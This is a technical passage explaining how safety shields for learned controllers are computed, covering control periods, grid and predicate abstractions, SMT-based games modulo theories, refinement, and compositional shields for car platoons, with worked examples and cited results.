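Earlier margins of this kind could be large because they were proportional to a constant that measures how quickly the system's equations change from one state to the next. Here the designer chooses $\bar u$, but the choice depends on the radius. For example, suppose a pendulum has to stay within 0.2 radians of its target position. A ball with a radius of 0.018 radians can move at the pendulum's full speed of 0.1 radians per second. With 0.1 seconds between control decisions, the margin would grow by another 0.005 radians. Reducing the radius to 0.01 radians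 would shrink both the radius term and this addition, but would also limit the ball to a tenth of the pendulum's full speed.

### Recording the violation

The designer can also change the model so that a violation is still visible at the next decision. For the barrier, the designer adds one variable $z$ that starts at 0, becomes 1 as soon as the car touches the barrier, and never returns to 0. The safe set consists of the states with $z=0$. If the car touches the barrier between two decisions, $z$ is 1 at the second. Safety at every decision therefore implies safety in between, and the soundness theorem applies unchanged.

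The bouncing-ball model of Brorholt and colleagues uses this device, with a location called "Stop" that the ball never leaves once it enters. The tool checks the state only when the player can act, but by then the location shows whether the ball has stopped. The half of the grid for "Stop" is unsafe from the start, so it adds nothing to the search for safe cells.

A variable that recorded only whether the car is in the barrier *now* would be useless, because it would be back at 0 by the next decision. The program that computes the transitions also has to find the moment of contact, as it does for a bounce. A simulator that advances in steps of 0.1 seconds moves the car 12 centimetres at a time, so it would detect the barrier but could step over a post 5 centimetres thick.

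### What each remedy costs

The table gives the shield for the car in front of the barrier, with cells 0.2 metres wide and exact transitions.

| Rule | Car may stand at positions up to | Driving forbidden from | Can the car pass through the barrier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety at decisions only | 10.0 m | 9.4 to 9.8 m | Yes, from 9.8 to 10.0 m |
| Whole period checked, or contact recorded | 10.0 m | 9.4 to 10.0 m | No |
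| Barrier widened by 0.3 m | 9.6 m | 9.0 to 9.6 m | No |

Checking the whole period and recording the contact give the same shield, because both remove an action exactly when some path from the cell touches the barrier. Here, they remove only the action that causes the crash. Widening the barrier takes away 0.4 metres of road on each side, 0.3 for the margin and 0.1 for the cell that straddles its edge.

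The loss can be worse for a vehicle moving in two dimensions, because the margin doesn't depend on the direction of travel. For a vehicle travelling at 1.2 m/s, the margins narrow a one-metre doorway to 0.4 metres, even if the vehicle is driving straight through, and they completely close a 0.6-metre doorway. Widening still takes the least computation of the three remedies, because it uses the transitions that the designer already has. Of the other two, one needs an enclosure of the whole path and the other needs a model that detects contact.

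### When braking never works

All three remedies have smaller drawbacks or are easier to compute when the control period is shorter. But a period that is too short for the grid can leave the shield with no safe actions.

Suppose the car's speed cells are 1 m/s wide, standing still has its own cell, and the brakes slow the car by 1 m/s every second. With a control period of 0.1 seconds, a car that starts braking at 4.9 m/s ends the period at 4.8 m/s, still in the 4–5 cell. The model therefore has an arrow from this cell back to itself. The environment can choose that arrow every time, so in the model the car can brake forever without slowing down. Solving the game therefore removes every state in which the car is moving towards a wall, however far away the wall is.

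With a period of one second, every speed in the cell 4–5 drops to between 3 and 4, so the arrow disappears. In general, braking at a rate $b$ is certain to move the car out of its speed cell if the cell's width $w$ satisfies

$$w\le b\tau.$$

The satellite's cells had to meet a similar condition.

Narrower speed cells also satisfy this inequality, but the model then loses precision in the position when the period is short. The table gives the distances the model requires for a car at just under 5 m/s, measured from the far edge of its position cell. The real braking distance is 12.5 metres.

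| Period | Speed cells | Position cells | Cells for 50 m of road | Distance to brake | Distance to coast for one period, then brake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 1 m/s | 0.5 m | 500 | never stops | never stops |
| 0.1 s | 0.1 m/s | 0.5 m | 5,000 | 25 m | 25.5 m |
| 0.1 s | 0.1 m/s | 0.05 m | 50,000 | 13.75 m | 14.25 m |
| 1 s | 1 m/s | 0.5 m | 500 | 12.5 m | 17.5 m |

In the second row, braking takes 50 periods. However slowly the car is moving, it may be close enough to the edge of its position cell to cross into the next one. The model therefore has to allow it to advance a whole cell in each period, for a total of 25 metres. With a period of one second, braking takes only five periods, so there are fewer chances to lose precision. In this example no precision is lost, because the greatest distances covered in the five periods happen to be multiples of the cell width.

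The last column shows the drawback of the longer period. A car that coasts has to keep coasting for a full second, so the shield forbids coasting once the wall is less than 17.5 metres away. The finest grid allows coasting 3.25 metres closer to the wall, but has a hundred times as many cells. A longer period also makes the boxes from the growth bound larger. If the designer widens obstacles instead, the longer period increases the margin needed at 5 m/s from 0.25 to 2.5 metres.

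An arrow from a cell to itself does harm only if the system has to leave the cell to be safe. In the ball's energy coordinates, the velocity cells are slightly wider than the change gravity causes in one period, so the model allows the ball to hang in the air for ever. This doesn't affect the shield, because a ball that hangs in the air is safe.

### A slower controller that seems safer

Schutz, Vallon and colleagues (2025) show in *On Sampling Time and Invariance* that the usual calculation can give a smaller set of safe states for a controller that reacts more often, although one would expect a larger set. Their system is a point on a line, with position and speed each limited to the range from −10 to 10. The controller chooses an acceleration within the same limits and holds it for one period. For periods of 0.5 and 1.5, they compute the largest set of states from which the controller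 can stay within the limits at every decision. They use the exact equations and no grid, so merged cells cannot affect the result. The set for the short period lies strictly inside the set for the long one.

Position 9 with speed 7 is one of the states that only the slow controller seems able to handle. With the strongest braking, the position after a time $t$ is

$$9+7t-5t^2.$$

At $t=1.5$ the point is at 8.25 with speed −8, well within the limits, and it can come to rest in one more period. But it is outside the limits at $t=0.5$, when it is at 11.25, and at $t=1$, when it is at 11. The fast controller can do no better, since the braking is already as hard as possible. It differs only in that its calculation includes these two moments. To demonstrate this in simulation, Schutz and colleagues take a state that only the larger set contains and compute commands that bring it to the origin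 at the long period. When they apply the same commands in steps of 0.5, or to the continuous system, the point breaks the limits.

The calculation for the short period has the same flaw on a smaller scale. Between decisions, the point can exceed a position limit by up to $A\tau^2/8$, which is 2.8 when decisions are 1.5 apart and 0.3 when they are 0.5 apart.

To compare periods fairly, Schutz and colleagues keep the short time step and let the controller change its command only every $M$ steps. A state belongs to the new set only if some command, held for $M$ steps, keeps the next $M$ states in the set. They prove that these sets shrink as $M$ grows, provided that the algorithm computing them finishes. This is because a command that keeps the system in a set for $M+1$ steps also does so for the first $M$, and a controller that may choose every $M$ steps can then choose again from a state still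 in the set.

This is stricter than safety, because the intermediate states have to lie in the set, not just within the limits. In return, a running controller can switch from slow to fast decisions at any decision time, since every state that is safe for the slow controller is safe for the fast one. Before switching back, it has to steer the system into the slow controller's smaller safe set.

The basic version checks safety only at whole time steps. A second version adds a disturbance meant to cover everything the model leaves out, including the motion within a step. This disturbance grows until the next measurement. If its bound is correct, the guarantee holds at every moment, but a very cautious bound may leave the set empty. The paper's example of a point on a line illustrates how the sets shrink, but its bound of 0.2 in the first step is too small to cover the motion within a step.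 A point at position 10 moving outwards at speed 2 leaves the limits immediately, yet it still belongs to the set for $M=1$ because it is back inside them half a time unit later.

### Irregular decisions

Real controllers don't always decide at equal intervals, since a processor may be busy or the next decision may depend on an event. UPPAAL COSHY allows this because it simulates each action until the player has its next choice. Brorholt and colleagues tried a version of the ball example in which the time between decisions varies randomly from 0.05 to 0.1 seconds instead of staying fixed at 0.1. The tool produced a slightly different shield.

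For a sound shield, the set of possible successors has to include the outcome of every possible waiting time. If the waiting time can be anything from $\tau_{\min}$ to $\tau_{\max}$,

$$R(s,a)=\bigcup_{\tau_{\min}\le\tau\le\tau_{\max}}R_\tau(s,a),$$

where $R_\tau(s,a)$ contains the states that the system can be in after a time $\tau$. In the game, the environment then chooses the waiting time as well. Since UPPAAL COSHY draws waiting times at random, it can miss the most dangerous one, just as it can miss the worst bounce.

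Deciding at irregular intervals combines the drawbacks of long and short periods. The longest wait determines how far an obstacle has to be widened and how much road the car needs for coasting. The shortest wait determines how narrow the speed cells have to be, because every wait during braking could be that short. If the car decides every 0.5 to 1 seconds, it needs the margins of a one-second period and speed cells no wider than 0.5 m/s.

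### Barrier functions

Another line of research deals with the time between decisions without using a grid. It uses a control barrier function $h$, with $h\le0$ in the safe states. Like the polynomials in the shields of Zhu and colleagues, $h$ must never become positive, but it is allowed to rise, though only slowly when it is close to zero and not at all at zero. A digital controller checks this condition only when it chooses a command, so the condition needs a margin that keeps the system safe until the next check.

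*Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (Breeden, Garg and Panagou, 2021) compares several margins. One assumes that the system may move at its top speed for the whole period $T$. For a car with a top speed of 1.2 m/s that decides every 0.5 seconds, this margin forbids driving forwards within 0.6 metres of a wall. Widening the obstacle requires only 0.3 metres, because it uses the decisions at both ends of the period.

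A better condition uses a bound $\eta\ge0$ on the second derivative of $h$:

$$\dot h_k\le-\frac{\gamma}{T}h_k-\frac12T\eta,\qquad 0<\gamma\le1,$$

where $h_k$ and $\dot h_k$ are the values at the decision. At a time $t$ into the period, $h$ is then at most

$$\left(1-\frac{\gamma t}{T}\right)h_k-\frac12\eta\,t\,(T-t),$$

and neither term is positive. Breeden and colleagues prove that the amount subtracted for the time between decisions is at most half as large as with the speed bound. For the car it is zero, because the speed doesn't change during a period. With $\gamma=1$, the condition requires only that the next step is no longer than the distance to the wall.

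These conditions assume that the command directly affects how fast $h$ changes. This isn't true for a vehicle that controls its acceleration, because acceleration changes the speed first and the position only afterwards. Liu, Xiao and Belta (2025), in *Sampling-Aware Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical and Finite-Time Constrained Control*, extend the method to such cases with a similar correction. They simulated a small vehicle that had five seconds to get past a round obstacle and reach a target behind it, with a new command chosen every 0.1 seconds, and tested four starting directions. With the standard condition, the vehicle cut through the edge of the obstacle when it started in either of the two directions that pointed most directly at it. With the correction, it stayed safe, but from all four directions it reached a point where no command met all the conditions. With a relaxed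 version, which lets $h$ come closer to zero but not cross it, the vehicle reached the target every time.

The correction is only as reliable as its bound on the second derivative. Liu and colleagues estimate the bound from three to five points in each period and add an allowance for the variation between them.

A barrier condition covers only the next control period and doesn't by itself ensure that a permitted command will exist at the next decision, which is why the experiment ran into dead ends. A safety game removes dead ends in advance, but it needs a grid. The grid grows quickly with the number of variables, and the vehicle in this experiment already has four.

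## A controller with numeric inputs: predicate abstraction

With $x$ for the car's position, $v$ for its speed and $W$ for the position of the wall, the braking car's control envelope allowed braking if $p$ holds and coasting if $q$ holds:

$$p:\ x+\tfrac12v^2\le W,\qquad q:\ x+v\tau+\tfrac12v^2\le W.$$

Since $q$ implies $p$, a model that records only which of these conditions hold needs three states: both hold, only $p$ holds, or neither does. Solving the safety game on this model gives the same rule as the envelope. With a period of 0.1 seconds, a car at 5 m/s may coast if the wall is at least 13 metres away, which is the exact minimum safe distance. The finest grid used 50,000 cells and required 14.25 metres.

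Conditions like $p$ and $q$ are predicates, and a model whose states record only which predicates hold is a predicate abstraction. With $n$ predicates it has at most $2^n$ states, however many variables the system has. A grid is the special case in which every predicate has the form "$x$ is below $c$". For the ten-litre tank, the nine predicates $x<1, x<2, \dots, x<9$ have 512 combinations of truth values, but only ten can occur, one for each one-litre band, because a level below 3 litres is also below 4.

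The three-state model works so well because someone had already found the right predicates. A designer who doesn't have them has to start with a few, such as those in the safety requirement, and add others as needed.

### Asking a solver for the transitions

The abstract states no longer have to be boxes, so a program needs another way to compute the moves between them. It can use an SMT solver (for "satisfiability modulo theories"), a program that looks for numbers satisfying a combination of arithmetic conditions, or proves that none exist. Let $C(s)$ mean that state $s$ meets the conditions of abstract state $C$. The model has an arrow for action $a$ from $C$ to $C'$ if the solver can satisfy

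$$C(s)\ \wedge\ s'\in R(s,a)\ \wedge\ C'(s').$$

For the tank, an arrow from band 4 to band 2 with the valve shut would require $4\le x<5$, $x-1\le x'\le x$ and $2\le x'<3$. These conditions have no solution, so there is no arrow. If the household can draw 2 litres per second, the middle condition becomes $x-2\le x'\le x$, and the solver can return $x=4.5$ and $x'=2.5$, which is the move missing from the model of the leaking tank.

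The transition rule is the same as for grids, and every concrete state still belongs to exactly one abstract state, so the soundness proof applies unchanged. If the solver runs out of time, the program can add the arrow anyway, which at worst makes the shield more conservative.

### A game played with numbers

Predicates can also describe numbers that the two players choose. Rodríguez and Sánchez (2023), in *Boolean Abstractions for Realizability Modulo Theories (Extended version)*, study controllers that receive numbers at each step and answer with numbers of their own. They write the requirement in linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" ($\square$) and "at the next step" ($\bigcirc$) to ordinary logic. In their running example, the environment picks $x$, the controller answers with $y$, and the requirement is

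$$\square\big[\,(x<2\to\bigcirc(y>1))\ \wedge\ (x\ge2\to y<x)\,\big].$$

Over the integers, the environment wins in two steps. It first plays 1, which forces the controller to pick a $y$ above 1 at the next step. It then plays 2, so $y$ must also be below 2, and no integer lies between 1 and 2. Over the real numbers, the controller wins by playing 1.5 every time.

Both players have infinitely many numbers to choose from, but the requirement depends only on whether three conditions hold. One might therefore replace them with true-or-false variables, $s_0$ for $x<2$, $s_1$ for $y>1$ and $s_2$ for $y<x$, and solve the resulting finite game:

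$$\square\big[\,(s_0\to\bigcirc s_1)\ \wedge\ (\neg s_0\to s_2)\,\big].$$

This game has the wrong winner whichever player sets the variables. If the controller can set $s_1$ and $s_2$ independently, it wins by always making both true, even over the integers, where it should lose. A shield built on this strategy would eventually need an integer between 1 and 2, which does not exist. If the environment sets $s_2$, the environment wins by making $s_0$ and $s_2$ false, even over the reals, where the controller should win. Neither player can control $s_2$ alone, because whether $y<x$ holds depends on both players' numbers.

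Excluding impossible combinations does not solve the problem. Over the integers, $x\ge2$, $y>1$ and $y<x$ can all hold, for example when $x=3$ and $y=2$. A game that allowed every possible combination would therefore let the controller choose $y>1$ and $y<x$ whenever $x\ge2$, even when $x=2$ and no integer $y$ satisfies both.

### Computing the possible reactions

Rodríguez and Sánchez instead work out exactly which combinations the controller can bring about after each move by the environment. They call a combination of truth values a choice, and the set of choices available for a given $x$ a reaction. If $f_c(x,y)$ means that $x$ and $y$ produce choice $c$, then the controller has exactly reaction $r$ when

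$$\bigwedge_{c\in r}\exists y.\,f_c(x,y)\ \ \wedge\ \ \bigwedge_{c\notin r}\forall y.\,\neg f_c(x,y).$$

An SMT solver checks whether any $x$ satisfies this formula, and the abstraction keeps the reactions for which one does. The example has three such reactions over the integers and three over the reals:

| Environment's number | $y>1$ and $y<x$ | $y>1$ and $y\ge x$ | $y\le1$ and $y<x$ | $y\le1$ and $y\ge x$ |
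|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integers, $x<2$ | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Integers, $x=2$ | no | yes | yes | no |
| Integers, $x>2$ | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Reals, $x\le1$ | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Reals, $1<x<2$ | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Reals, $x\ge2$ | yes | yes | yes | no |

In the repaired game, the environment picks a row and the controller picks a choice marked "yes" in that row. The game's state also records whether the previous $x$ was below 2, because the controller must then choose a $y$ above 1. Over the integers, the controller loses if the environment picks $x=2$ when this requirement applies, because no available choice has both $y>1$ and $y<x$. The environment can always play a number below 2 and then play 2, so it wins from every state. Over the reals, the row for $x\ge2$ includes a choice with both $y>1$ and $y<x$, and both other rows include one with $y>1$.

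Rodríguez and Sánchez prove that the abstract game always has the same winner as the original, which grids for continuous systems rarely achieve. This holds because the requirement relates different steps only through which conditions are true at each one, so the numbers do not need to be kept once a step is over.

This is a serious limitation for physical systems. In *From Realizability Modulo Theories to Synthesis Modulo Theories Part 1* (2023), the same researchers note that their abstraction cannot relate values across time, and that the problem becomes undecidable in logics that can. The tank model needs such a relation, because the next level is the current level plus the net flow. The method can enforce a rule such as "keep the valve open below 4 litres", but it cannot derive the 4-litre threshold from the flows. A designer has to get the rule from elsewhere, or use the solver to compute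 transitions between states and accept that some sequences of transitions may be spurious.

The number of candidate reactions also grows fast with the number of conditions. Three conditions give 8 choices and $2^8=256$ candidates, and five give more than four billion. A faster version of the method uses each answer from the solver to exclude other candidates. In later experiments by the group, the abstraction took 3 to 7 seconds for specifications with up to 36 conditions.

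### Turning the game into a shield

Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories*, build shields from this abstraction. Before the agent starts, their program computes the reactions, solves the finite game and stores its winning region, which contains every safe choice in every state. At each step the shield then does the following:

1. It finds the reaction to which the environment's number $x$ belongs.
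2. It checks which conditions hold for $x$ and the agent's proposed $y$. This gives the agent's choice.
3. If the winning region contains that choice, the shield lets $y$ through.
4. Otherwise it picks a choice from the winning region and asks an SMT solver for a number $y'$ that produces it. The game must allow this choice for the current $x$, so such a number always exists.

In their example, the input $x$ and the output $y$ are integers. The output must exceed 9 one step after any $x$ below 10, and must be at most $x$ whenever $x$ is at least 10. Suppose the environment's inputs are 15, 15, 7, 5 and 10, and the agent's outputs are 6, 5, 13, 16 and 11. The first four outputs are safe, but the fifth must be above 9 and at most 10. The shield replaces 11 with 10, the only integer that meets both conditions.

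If several corrections are safe, the solver can look for the one closest to the agent's proposal. If the permitted values are 6 to 9 and the agent proposes 4, the shield returns 6.

Calling a solver at every step can be a problem for a small embedded computer. Rodríguez, Gorostiaga and Sánchez (2024) point out in *Predictable and Performant Reactive Synthesis Modulo Theories via Functional Synthesis* that the solver may be slow, may not finish, and may give different answers to the same query. They instead compute a formula for each correction in advance. For example, if $x\ge2$ and the controller needs a $y$ with $1<y\le x$, the formula can be $y=2$, or $y=x$ if the designer prefers the largest safe value.

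### What makes these shields conservative

The program can save time by storing a single winning strategy instead of the whole winning region. The shield then blocks every $y$ whose true conditions differ from those the strategy chose, even if $y$ is safe. Such a shield would be pointless for true-or-false outputs, because the agent would have to copy the strategy exactly, but with numeric outputs the agent can still choose any value that makes the same conditions true.

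Leaving out some reactions also saves time. In the shield example, $x=9$ leaves the controller two choices, while any smaller $x$ leaves it the same two and a third, a $y$ greater than $x$ but at most 9. An adversarial environment gains nothing by offering the extra choice, so the program can treat every $x$ below 9 as if it were 9 without changing the winner. But a real environment may still produce a smaller $x$, and the simplified shield then lacks the third choice. If $x$ is 0 and the agent proposes 2, the shield may replace 2 with −1, although 2 was harmless. The most permissive shield needs every reaction and the entire winning region.

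Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues tested their shields on 13 specifications from a 2019 method by Wu and colleagues and measured how long a running shield took to make each decision. Checking and correcting the true-or-false values took a few microseconds at most. Their method was about 2.2 times as fast as Wu's at this step, even though the time for Wu's method covered only the check. Finding the final number took far longer, an average of 157 microseconds with their method and 557 with Wu's. Their method also averaged 157 microseconds over the integers, which Wu's can't handle because it is limited to linear arithmetic over the reals. Asking for the closest safe number increased that average to 171.

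These times are short enough for most of the control periods in the earlier examples. The experiment didn't measure how often the shields overrode an agent, so it gives little evidence about permissiveness.

### Explaining why no shield exists

When the game has no safe states, the designer needs to know whether the requirement contradicts itself or the model gives the environment too much power. The environment's full winning strategy contains the answer, but it may be too large to read. Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields*, look for the shortest way the environment can force a violation. They make $k$ copies of the requirement $\varphi$, one for each step, and ask a solver whether

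$$\exists x_0,\dots,x_{k-1}\ \ \forall y_0,\dots,y_{k-1}:\ \neg(\varphi_0\wedge\dots\wedge\varphi_{k-1}).$$

Obligations that fall after the last step count as met. For the integer example, the solver finds nothing with $k=1$. With $k=2$ it finds $x_0=1$ and $x_1=2$, which together defeat every controller. For the water tank whose household could draw 2 litres per second, a similar explanation would be that the household draws 2 litres every second.

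Sometimes no fixed list of inputs works, and the environment has to respond to the controller. Suppose that after $x=7$, a negative $y$ requires the next $y$ to be greater than 9, and any other $y$ requires it to be at most 9. Suppose also that $x=10$ requires $y<10$ and $x=18$ requires $y>18$. The environment plays 7, then plays 10 if $y$ was negative and 18 otherwise. In both cases the controller has no legal integer to play, but neither 10 nor 18 would work if the environment had to choose it in advance. To find such explanations, the solver has to alternate the quantifiers, checking whether there is an $x_0$ such that for every $y_0$ there is an $x_1$, and so on.

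The two kinds of explanation can reveal different mistakes in the model. Rodríguez and colleagues describe a drone in turbulent wind. A fixed sequence of gusts that always causes a crash indicates that the model's wind is too strong. An explanation in which the wind reverses in response to how the drone recovers may mean that the model lets the wind change direction unrealistically fast.

They compared two ways of searching on 16 specifications. The direct search passes the arithmetic formula to an SMT solver, and the Boolean search applies the Boolean abstraction and then searches over true-or-false variables. For fixed lists of up to 100 steps, the Boolean search took 8 to 14 seconds and the direct search took 11 to 19. Counting the time to compute the abstraction, though, the Boolean search was faster in only nine of the 16 cases. Its advantage is clearer when the environment may respond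 to the controller. For ten steps, it finished all 16 cases in 6 to 89 minutes each, while the direct search finished 11 and was slower on every one.

### Adding predicates when the game is lost

When a system's values carry over from one step to the next, the controller can lose the abstract game even though it can win the real one. Refinement then has to remove the spurious moves. Henzinger, Jhala and Majumdar (2003) proposed checking whether the environment's winning play is possible in the real game and, if it isn't, adding a predicate that rules it out.

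The ten-litre tank without the three-second rule shows how this works. Suppose the model starts with the two predicates from the safety requirement, $x<1$ and $x<9$. All safe levels then form one abstract state, and the environment has a winning answer to both actions. If the agent shuts the valve, the level may fall below 1, and if it opens the valve, the level may rise to 9. For this plan to be real, there must be a level from which both answers are possible:

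$$1\le x<9,\qquad x-1<1,\qquad x+2\ge9.$$

The second condition requires a level below 2 and the third requires a level of at least 7, so the solver finds no solution. The environment's plan would work only if the tank were almost empty and almost full at once. Adding the predicate $x<2$ separates the levels where shutting the valve is dangerous from the others. The agent now wins by opening the valve between 1 and 2 litres and shutting it at 2 litres or above.

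An environment plan that covers several seconds branches wherever the agent has a choice, and the test must cover every branch. A program can work backwards from the unsafe states, computing at each point the levels from which the environment can really carry out the rest of its plan. If no starting level remains, the plan is spurious, and the conditions computed along the way supply new predicates.

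Refinement of this kind normally stops as soon as the agent wins, which is too early for a shield. The tank's shield now forbids opening the valve from 2 to 9 litres, because opening it at 7 litres or above might bring the level to 9. Adding the predicate $x<7$ allows both actions from 2 to 7 litres. The resulting shield is identical to the one from the one-litre grid, but needs five ranges of level instead of ten bands.

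### Possible and guaranteed transitions

To decide where refinement is still worthwhile, a program can compute two kinds of transition, as de Alfaro and Roy do. A transition from $C$ to $C'$ is possible if some state in $C$ can make the move, and guaranteed if every state in $C$ can:

$$\text{possible: }\ \exists s\in C\ \ \exists s'\in R(s,a)\cap C',\qquad \text{guaranteed: }\ \forall s\in C\ \ \exists s'\in R(s,a)\cap C'.$$

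The program solves the game twice. If the agent wins from an abstract state when the environment may use every possible transition, it also wins from there on the real system. If the environment wins from an abstract state using only guaranteed transitions, the agent has no safe strategy from any real state in it. If neither happens, the model is too coarse to give an answer for that abstract state, and only such states need splitting.

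With its first two predicates, the tank model is undecided. The environment wins if it can use every possible transition, but no guaranteed transition takes the level outside the range of 1 to 9 litres, because the inflow and outflow may balance or the household may draw nothing. After the split at 2 litres, the agent wins even if the environment can use every possible transition.

The same test works for individual actions. Opening the valve between 2 and 9 litres has a possible transition to the unsafe levels but not a guaranteed one, so it is unclear whether the shield must forbid it. After the split at 7 litres, opening is never dangerous below 7, and from 7 upwards the transition to the unsafe levels is guaranteed. Likewise, shutting the valve between 1 and 2 litres has a guaranteed transition to a level below 1. Every action the shield forbids is therefore actually unsafe, and no further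 predicate can make the shield more permissive.

### When refinement never ends

Some games need infinitely many refinements. The point that circles an obstacle is an example if the solver can use only linear predicates. These produce pieces with straight edges, which, like grid cells, cannot form a ring. Each new predicate can rule out the current spurious path to the obstacle, but a longer one remains. With the single predicate $x^2+y^2\ge0.25$, which is true when the point is at least 0.5 from the centre, the solver would solve the game immediately.

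Choosing better predicates can't always help, because games with infinitely many states are undecidable in general. Heim and Dimitrova (2026) instead work directly on the infinite game in *Modular Attractor Acceleration in Infinite-State Games (Full Version)*. They describe a set of states by a formula and repeatedly add the states from which a player can force the game into that set in one step. When that player is the environment and the starting set is the unsafe states, this is the elimination procedure from the water tank, with formulas in place of lists of cells.

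The procedure may also run forever. Suppose an integer $y$ falls by 1 at every step whatever the agent does, and $y\le0$ is unsafe. The procedure adds $y\le1$, then $y\le2$, and so on. Acceleration replaces these rounds with a single argument. Because $y$ is an integer that keeps falling, it eventually reaches 0 from any positive starting value, so no starting value is safe.

Heim and Dimitrova build complicated arguments of this kind from simple ones. In one of their games, a player must lower $y$ to 0. Sometimes the player can lower $y$, but the environment then resets $x$ to any number. At other times the player can only lower $x$, and once $x$ reaches 0, the player can lower $y$ again. At every step, either $y$ falls, or $y$ stays the same and $x$ falls. Since $x$ can't fall forever without reaching 0, $y$ eventually falls. Heim and Dimitrova report that earlier tools could not solve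 this game.

They compared their program with others on 239 games and specifications from the literature, with a 20-minute limit for each. The number for Issy, the tool they extended, is the total minus its time-outs and failures.

| Program | Method | Problems it could accept | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heim and Dimitrova's | Direct, with combined arguments | 239 | 195 |
| Issy | Direct, with acceleration | 239 | 191 |
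| Issy without acceleration | Direct | 239 | 113 |
| MuVal | Solves fixpoint equations | 239 | 84 |
| Syntheos | Abstraction | 180 | 47 |
| sweap | Abstraction | 206 | 20 |

The two versions of Issy show that acceleration makes a large difference. The results for the abstraction tools are harder to interpret because more than half of their runs ended in an error or ran out of memory, and most problems had to be translated automatically. For sweap, which doesn't accept unbounded inputs, the translation had to spread each number over several steps. Many of the problems also involve reaching a goal, where acceleration is especially useful, while a shield only has to avoid unsafe states.

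In most of these runs, the programs only had to determine who wins. Constructing a strategy can take much longer. For one of Heim and Dimitrova's new test problems, finding the winner took 1 second and constructing the strategy took 353 seconds. A shield requires more than a strategy because it has to identify every safe action.

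## A platoon of cars: leaving variables out and splitting the model

Three variables describe a car that follows another: its own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the distance between them. Brorholt and colleagues computed a shield for this cruise-control problem on a grid of 1.5 million cells. If the agent's car is standing still and the car ahead is close or reversing fast, the shield makes the agent reverse.

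The cell count is consistent with a grid that has about 60 intervals for each speed and 400 for the distance. Each additional car adds a speed and a distance, which multiplies the number of cells by about 24,000. A single grid for ten cars would need more than $10^{41}$ cells. The designer therefore has to leave variables out or replace the large model with several small ones.

### When a variable can be left out

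Let $x$ be the variables the model keeps, $z$ the variables it leaves out, and $Z$ the set of values $z$ can take. Leaving out $z$ is a change of coordinates, $f(x,z)=x$, so the soundness proof from the satellite example applies as long as the transitions and the cells initially counted as safe allow for every $z\in Z$.

Leaving out $z$ loses nothing if $z$ affects neither safety nor how the other variables change. For example, on a straight road, only the distance between the cars matters, not their absolute positions. In the bouncing-ball model, the hit counter is also irrelevant to safety. The clock that times the player's decisions does matter, but it can also be left out because it always reads zero when the player chooses, so $Z$ contains only one value.

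If the variable does matter, allowing every value is still sound but can be very conservative. Suppose the speeds range from −10 to 20 m/s, the agent can change its own speed by at most 2 m/s each second, and the distance must stay between 0 and 200 metres. If the model leaves out the speed of the car ahead, that car may drive at 20 m/s in one second and at −10 m/s in the next. An agent driving at 20 m/s needs 15 seconds to match the reversing car's speed, and the distance shrinks by 225 metres in that time. No permitted distance is large enough, so the game removes every state in which the agent drives at 20 m/s. The same happens for any speed above about 18 m/s. But if the agent is limited to 18 m/s and the car ahead keeps driving at 20 m/s, the distance eventually exceeds 200 metres. The game therefore removes all the other states too.

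UPPAAL COSHY instead sets each omitted variable to its value in the model's initial state. Brorholt and colleagues warn that this can make a shield unsound. They recommend omitting a variable only if it always has the same value when the agent acts, or if it is used only to record performance.

For example, suppose the car ahead drives at 10 m/s in the initial state and the user omits its speed. Every simulated period then starts with that car at 10 m/s, so in one second it can brake only to 8 m/s and still covers 9 metres. An agent at 10 m/s loses at most 1 metre of the gap by holding its speed for a second, and can then brake to avoid losing more. The shield therefore allows it to hold its speed even 2 metres behind the other car.

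Now suppose both cars are driving at 10 m/s, 12 metres apart, and the car ahead keeps braking. The shield allows the agent to hold its speed while the distance falls to 11, 8 and then 3 metres. By then the car ahead has slowed to 4 m/s. In the next second the agent covers at least 9 metres, even if it brakes, and the car ahead covers at most 5, so they collide.

A default value is safe if it is the worst case in every situation. No speed meets this condition here, because the worst case is a reversing car for collisions and a fast car for the 200-metre limit.

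### One shield per car

In *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024) give each car in a platoon its own small model. They number the cars from back to front. The environment controls the front car, and a separate agent controls each of the others. Car $i$ observes its own speed $v_i$, the speed $v_{i+1}$ of the car ahead and the distance $d_i$ between them. The limits are the same as in the example above. Once a second, each car can speed up, slow down or hold its speed. Car $i$'s model allows the car ahead to take any of these three actions.

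The platoon is safe if $0<d_i<200$ for every $i$, so it would be enough for each shield to guarantee its own car's distance. But only car 1, at the back, has such a shield. In this model, a collision stops both cars and leaves them uncontrollable. Car 2 cannot prevent car 1 from driving into it, and after that collision it can no longer keep out of the way of car 3. Observing the distance to car 1 would not help, because car 2 still could not prevent the collision.

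Assume-guarantee reasoning solves this problem. It uses statements of the form $\langle A\rangle\,M\,\langle P\rangle$, which *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013) defines as follows: whenever component $M$ is part of a system that satisfies assumption $A$, the system also guarantees $P$. Car 1's shield guarantees, without any assumption, that car 1 never hits car 2. Car 2's shield can then assume that nothing hits it from behind and guarantee that car 2 never hits car 3, and so on up the platoon. In general, if $\varphi_i$ is the guarantee of agent $i$, each shield has to satisfy

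$$\langle\,\varphi_1\cap\dots\cap\varphi_{i-1}\,\rangle\ \text{agent } i\ \langle\,\varphi_i\,\rangle.$$

The proof follows the same order. Agent 1's guarantee holds unconditionally, which makes agent 2's assumption true. Agent 2's guarantee therefore holds too, and so on for the remaining agents.

When the designer computes the shields, nobody knows yet how the trained agents will drive. Each model therefore allows everything the earlier agents could do under the most permissive shield for their guarantees. The trained agents will do only some of this, so the later shields remain safe.

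All the cars face the same local problem, so one local shield can serve them all. Brorholt and colleagues computed it in 6.5 seconds and used it for all nine agents in a ten-car platoon. They also tried to compute a joint shield for just three cars, but stopped after 12 hours with less than 3 per cent done. When they reduced the maximum distance to 50 metres, the joint shield took 78 minutes and the local one took 3 seconds. These models use discrete speeds and distances, and the researchers leave continuous systems to future work.

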